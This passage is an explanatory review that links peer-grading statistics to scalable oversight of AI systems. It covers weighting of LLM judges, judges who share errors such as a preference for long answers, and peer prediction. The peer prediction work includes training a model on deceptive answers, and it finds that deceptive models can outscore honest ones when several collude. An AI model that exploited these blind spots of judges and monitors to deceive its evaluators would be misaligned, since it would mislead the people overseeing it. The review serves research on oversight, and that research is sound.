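The proof guarantees an advantage but not a large one. The method also has to be partly random, because no fixed rule is guaranteed to beat guessing in the two-report case, and an instructor would have trouble defending a grade that came from a weighted coin flip. Wang and Shah also assume that people's scores are consistent with the rankings they would give. They acknowledge that this assumption may fail when people spend little time on each judgment, as in crowdsourced tasks, where rankings are often easier and faster to give than scores. Most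 of the evidence that people compare better than they score comes from such tasks, so the proof doesn't contradict it.

The argument has since become partly about how long each method takes. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a paper on scientific peer review, agrees that rankings are not inherently more informative than scores, but it recommends that reviewers sort short summaries of papers because this is faster. Sorting ten takes about an hour, while scoring one takes about 15 minutes. At these rates, the time needed to score a paper eight times would be enough to place it in 20 sorted lists. Nobody has yet measured how accurately reviewers would place such summaries.

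### Larger classes

A class of 170 is tiny for an online course, and students in a larger class can't be expected to grade more papers each. *Aggregating partial rankings with applications to peer grading* (Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris, 2014) studies how much grading each student must do. In its scheme, every student ranks *k* papers and every paper goes to *k* students. Even with perfect graders, the whole order is certain only if every two papers appear together in some student's pile. This requires *k*(*k* − 1) to be at least the total number of papers minus one. Each student would have to rank at least 33 papers in a class of 1,000, and at least 142 in a class of 20,000.

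An approximate order takes far less work. If students rank correctly and the papers are distributed suitably, the expected share of pairs that a Borda count gets wrong is at most proportional to 1/*k*, however large the class. Like a poll, a paper's positions in its *k* piles indicate roughly what fraction of the class's papers are better, and a poll's accuracy depends mainly on the size of the sample. The equal piles also keep a paper's total from depending on how many graders it has.

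In simulations with 1,000 students, perfect graders who ranked eight papers each produced an order with 94.2% of pairs correct. Caragiannis and colleagues then simulated students whose chance of judging a pair correctly ranged from 50% to 100%. The final order still had 88.3% of pairs correct with eight papers each, and 81.6% with five. Giving more weight to better students did not significantly improve the order, probably because each student graded so few papers. In a follow-up, *How effective can simple ordinal peer grading be?* (2016), they found that the Borda count was nearly as good as the best rule in a much broader class whenever graders made mistakes.

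These figures are probably too optimistic for a real course. An 88.3% success rate means an 11.7% error rate, around half that of most methods at Cornell, even though each project there had more reviews. The simulated students made their mistakes independently and were no more likely to confuse two similar papers than two very different ones. The Cornell grades were also one person's judgment, so some of the error there may be the staff's.

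### Students who game the system

Real students with something to gain rarely grade at random. Since a ranking turns grades into a competition, one temptation is to mark rivals down. Caragiannis and colleagues consider rankings better than scores in this respect because a student can give every paper a low score but can't rank every paper last, though a student can still rank the strongest paper last.

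Graders may also be tempted to report a safe grade near the class average without reading the work. Such grades are rarely far from anyone else's, so a model that measures reliability by agreement may rate these graders as reliable. In *Better Peer Grading through Bayesian Inference*, Zarkoob, d'Eon and colleagues (2022) added a second quantity for each grader, the probability of making an effort. If a grader makes an effort, the grade follows PG1. Otherwise, it comes from a distribution concentrated mostly around the class average, with a small chance of any grade.

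They tested this on four offerings of a computer science course at the University of British Columbia, each with about 120 students who wrote 11 weekly essays. Modelling effort significantly improved predictions of unseen grades in the first two offerings, but not in the last two, where the staff had done more to discourage lazy grading. In simulations, the estimated reliabilities had a rank correlation of 0.6 with the true ones after one week of grading and 0.9 after eight. The correlation for effort was lower, at 0.3 after one week and about 0.7 later, because a lazy grade near the average looks like an honest grade for an average essay.

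In Raman and Joachims's models, a student who gives every assignment the same safe score has ranked them all as tied, and can still get a respectable reliability estimate (η). If an instructor forbade ties, a lazy student would have to choose some order, and the instructor could use η to detect a random one, as Raman and Joachims did with their simulated lazy graders.

One way to use such estimates fairly is to account for their uncertainty. Zarkoob and colleagues based each student's mark for grading on an optimistic estimate of the student's reliability, and used a pessimistic estimate to decide who needed more practice. Raman and Joachims also moved to Bayesian methods, which can provide a range of plausible values instead of a single best one. They published *Bayesian Ordinal Peer Grading* in 2015 and, in 2016, a case study of reviewing at KDD 2015, a data-mining conference.

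### The state of the evidence

Scores remain the norm in peer grading. In *Scaling Success*, a 2025 review of 122 studies, Paul, Mantravadi and colleagues found that 95 used ratings and 17 used rankings. They conclude that rankings are more reliable, and cite a study in which students' scores varied considerably while the order of the submissions stayed consistent. But they rely partly on the argument in Raman and Joachims's 2014 paper, which didn't test whether students rank better than they score. They also report that students struggle to rank submissions of similar quality, and that long lists lead to careless rankings.

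The review is more cautious about weighting graders by their agreement with others. In one study, grades weighted this way matched the true grades exactly 60.7% of the time, compared with 56.4% for TAs. But this weighting can suppress a correct minority opinion, and students can exploit it by submitting popular grades without doing the work. Paul and colleagues found no weighting method that was best everywhere. They suggest starting a course with practice on work that staff have already graded, and relying on agreement between students only afterward.

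## Judging AI output with unreliable people and models

Students in a peer-graded course mark work that they may not fully understand. Companies that build AI systems have a similar problem, which researchers call scalable oversight, when they supervise those systems using people or other AI models that cannot reliably judge the work unaided. Raman and Joachims make no claim about AI in their 2014 paper, but their model resembles this problem because it has hidden scores for the items, a reliability for each judge, and no answer key.

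### How comparisons train and rank AI models

To train a language model on people's preferences, a company collects pairs of answers to the same question and asks raters which is better. It then fits a reward model, a neural network that gives any answer a score. The usual method puts the scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the network until the formula predicts the raters' choices well. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. In peer grading, each score applies to one report, but a reward model also scores answers that no rater has seen, so any bias in the ratings carries over to those answers.

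Comparisons can also rank language models. On the public platform Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two models, and a variant of Bradley–Terry turns their votes into a ranking. Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so large language models, known as LLM judges, now do much of the scoring and comparing. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, cite evidence that these judges favour long answers, answers in a particular position, and their own answers.

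Most rankings count every judge equally, which distorts the scores when some judges are more reliable than others. Suppose half of the judges have a reliability of 3 and the other half answer at random. If two models' scores differ by 1, the reliable judges prefer the better model 95% of the time and the others 50%, so the better model wins 73% of all comparisons. If the scores differ by 2, it wins 75%. Plain Bradley–Terry converts these win rates into gaps of 0.98 and 1.09, so a gap that is twice as large looks only 12% larger.

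### Estimating which judges to trust

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each LLM judge a reliability γ and use the formula σ(γ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)), which is Raman and Joachims's Bradley–Terry model with γ in place of η. In their related-work section, they credit Chen and colleagues' model of crowd workers and Otani and colleagues' 2016 method for evaluating machine translation systems, and don't mention peer grading. Xu and colleagues' main theoretical addition is a proof that, with enough comparisons, the estimates settle on the true values and vary around them in a known way, which allows confidence intervals on the scores.

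They tested those intervals on simulated judges in four set-ups, ranging from 10 models and 5 judges to 100 models and 20 judges. A 95% interval should contain the true score 95% of the time. The intervals from plain Bradley–Terry contained it less often than that, and even less often as the number of comparisons grew, because they narrowed around the wrong values. The intervals from the model with γ stayed close to 95%, but these were the best conditions for that model because the simulated judges followed its formula exactly.

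In the clearest test against human judgments on real data, 10 LLM judges compared answers from 20 models on Chatbot Arena. Weighting the judges raised the rank correlation with a ranking fitted to human votes from 0.970 to 0.996, though the unweighted ranking had left little room for improvement. Weighting also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which Xu and colleagues count as a correction. But GPT-4's score of 0.728 was almost the same as Claude-v1's 0.725, and their confidence intervals overlapped almost entirely. On MT-Bench, a smaller benchmark, both methods put five models in the same order.

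The gain was larger in a pool of six weaker and two stronger judges, where weighting raised the rank correlation from 0.83 to 0.92. But the reference ranking came from fitting the weighted model to all the data, which gives that method an advantage. The estimated reliabilities ranged from 0.046 to 3.5. When two models' scores differ by 1, the least reliable judge would prefer the better model 51% of the time, and the most reliable judge would prefer it 97% of the time. The two judges with the highest estimates were the two the researchers had picked as good beforehand.

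Human raters of AI output also vary in reliability. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that each rater makes an informed choice with probability *q* and otherwise chooses at random. This is equivalent to the mixture formula of Chen and colleagues, except that it cannot reverse a rater's answers. In one of their datasets, people compared images from 28 compression models. When raters had not taken a screening test, plain Bradley–Terry found the best model in 24% of repeated samples, and the version with *q* found it in 61%. With screened raters, the figures were 98.9% and 99.9%. Estimating *q* barely changed agreement with the rest of the reference ranking in either group. Aczel and Theis worked for a company that sells this kind of evaluation, and the company paid for the study.

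The same pattern appears when LLM judges give scores instead of comparisons. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) estimates how sharply each judge's ratings respond to quality and where that judge draws the line between, for example, a 3 and a 4. In the main test, five LLM judges rated news summaries, chatbot replies and translations. Compared with a plain average, Ahn's method raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.521 to 0.556 on the summaries, from 0.672 to 0.705 on the replies, and from 0.416 to 0.426 on the translations.

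Weighting helped most when some judges agreed with the rest of the pool much more than others did. Ahn measures this unevenness from the ratings alone, so a user can check it before collecting any human labels. Across 60 random pools of five judges, the rank correlation between unevenness and the gain from weighting was 0.73 on the summaries and 0.61 on the chatbot replies. When Ahn added up to eight judges who rated at random, the plain average's correlation with human ratings of the summaries fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA's stayed between 0.543 and 0.562. In a pool of 14 judges who agreed more evenly, weighting added almost nothing (0.577 against 0.572).

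Choosing good judges can matter as much as weighting them. A single model from outside the main pool, gemma-4-31B, reached 0.566 on the summaries, better than the weighted pool of five. But finding such a judge requires human labels.

### Judges who are consistently wrong

The reliability parameter η has to be positive, so the model can discount a judge who answers at random but can't make use of one who is reliably wrong. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) replaces η with a trust value that can be negative. If a rater's trust is −1 and the score gap is 2, that rater prefers the better option only 12% of the time, so the model counts that rater's vote against an option as evidence for it.

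Allowing negative trust values creates an ambiguity, because reversing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The comparisons alone therefore can't show which of the two solutions is right. Hosseini and colleagues start with equal scores and equal positive trust in every rater, which lets the majority determine the direction. In simulations, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one who reversed every preference, but never with one reliable rater and three who reversed theirs. When the scores started at large random values instead, the method succeeded in only 36% of runs, even with three reliable raters out of four.

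They then used the method to train simulated robots on comparisons made by simulated raters. On a task called Sweep-Into, where one rater in four always reversed their preferences, it reached a success rate of about 85%, while a standard method that trusted all raters equally stayed near zero. On a walking task with few comparisons, a reversed rater was usually more useful than a random one, because consistent errors contain information. Raters who reversed their preferences only some of the time received trust values near zero or slightly above. Real raters are probably more often inconsistent in this way than completely reversed.

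Comparisons with known answers remove the need to rely on the majority. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) uses them to estimate each judge's accuracy *p*. It shows that, if judges err independently, the best weight for a vote is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A judge who is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85, and one who is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, so both are equally informative.

Li tested this on four benchmarks with between 38 and 174 judges. After using the known answers to correct over- and underconfidence, Li compared the full panel with the five most accurate judges. Keeping only those five raised the log loss, a measure that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, by 19% to 123%. This is a good argument against discarding weak judges when an answer key exists for some of the work, but the hardest problems in scalable oversight may not have one.

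### When most judges share a mistake

Without known answers, estimating reliability can fail completely. Suppose five judges compare pairs of answers, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Three always prefer the longer answer, and two always prefer the correct one. The correct answer is longer in half of the pairs. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every pair has the same large gap in score, so the fit only needs to determine which answer scores higher.

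If the scores follow length, the three length judges always match them and get a high reliability. The two accurate judges match them half the time, as coin flips would, so their best-fitting reliability is zero. The model then gives each length judge's vote a probability near 1 and each accurate judge's vote a probability of 0.5, so the five votes on a pair have a combined probability of about 1/4. If the scores follow correctness instead, the three length judges match them only half the time, and the combined probability is 1/8. The votes are therefore twice as probable on each pair when the scores follow length, and about a thousand times as probable over ten pairs.

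The fit follows length, is right half the time, and gives the two accurate judges almost no weight. If the gaps could vary, these two would keep a little weight, but length would still decide every pair on which the groups disagree. A simple vote count would pick the same answers, but it would show a 3–2 split on half of the pairs, where the weighted fit gives a near-certain answer. Negative trust values don't help either, because the accurate judges disagree with the length order only half the time. A few dozen pairs with known answers would reveal the problem, since the length judges would get about half of them wrong.

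LLM judges share mistakes, even with models of a different design. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges with Jev, a model that writes no text and returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. For 84 cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, according to human labels, the LLM judges repeated its answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. If the errors were independent, the expected rate would have been about 50.3%. For a second model of the same kind, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

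Some of these errors may be defensible, since 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several human raters were on items where those raters disagreed. But the excess of shared errors wasn't limited to the most confident ones, and adding judges did little to help. The median verdict of a jury didn't significantly beat its most accurate member in any condition. Rao and Callison-Burch also cite studies by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues that found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. If so, replacing weak judges with stronger ones could make the errors rarer but harder to detect by comparing judges.

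Ba and colleagues suggest overlapping training data and similar preference training as causes. On five benchmarks, the majority vote of between 5 and 17 LLM judges was wrong on 19% to 37% of items. Their method estimates which verdicts are risky without an answer key, partly by checking whether verdicts change when the two answers swap places or the instructions change. On Chatbot Arena, the error rate was 34.3% for all verdicts and 19.5% for the half the method rated safest. Swapping the answers can't expose a preference for length, though, because a judge with that preference picks the longer answer in either position.

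Other methods model the shared errors directly. In CARE, Zhao and colleagues try to separate quality from confounders, which are other features that influence several judges at once. Balasubramanian and colleagues use Ising models to represent how strongly each pair of judges' votes depend on each other. In Ahn's tests on the full benchmarks, CARE beat the plain average every time, for example by 0.544 to 0.521 on the summaries. AGORA, which doesn't model shared errors, did slightly better than CARE.

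This approach needs some further assumption because the votes alone can't show which group of judges is biased. With the five judges, a model might count the three length judges as a single vote because they always agree. But the two accurate judges also always agree, so they would become a single vote too, and every disagreement between the groups would end in a tie.

### Rewarding informative reports

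Peer prediction changes what judges gain from their reports instead of how much weight the reports get. It comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules create incentives, and it rewards a report for being informative about other people's reports. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how probable one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the improvement:

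score = log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer)

If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. If it falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the score is −0.7. The expert never has to decide which answer is correct. In theory, a report that carries no information scores 0, as when a student gives every assignment the same safe grade.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. This equilibrium also rewards participants at least as well as any other. The proof assumes that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. A second theorem relaxes this assumption, but it requires many participants and experts whose beliefs are a representative sample of the same population. Neither theorem covers participants who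 collude. Both theorems also concern honesty rather than accuracy, so the three length judges could report honestly and be very informative about one another without being accurate.

The experiments used about 37,000 questions from 85 subject areas. Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model was much smaller, with only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary LLM judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

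Peer prediction worked best when the expert was much weaker than the participants. LLM judges did worse than random guessing at detecting deception by models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so its predictions depend more on what the other participants report, and misleading reports reduce the accuracy of those predictions more.

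The advantage disappeared with stronger experts. In a test with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, scores from a 0.5-billion-parameter expert had a correlation of 0.19 with whether answers were correct, but those from a 7-billion-parameter expert had a correlation of −0.16. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged the answers directly, the correlation was 0.24. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

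The method can also fail when too many participants lie. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones whenever at least two participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.
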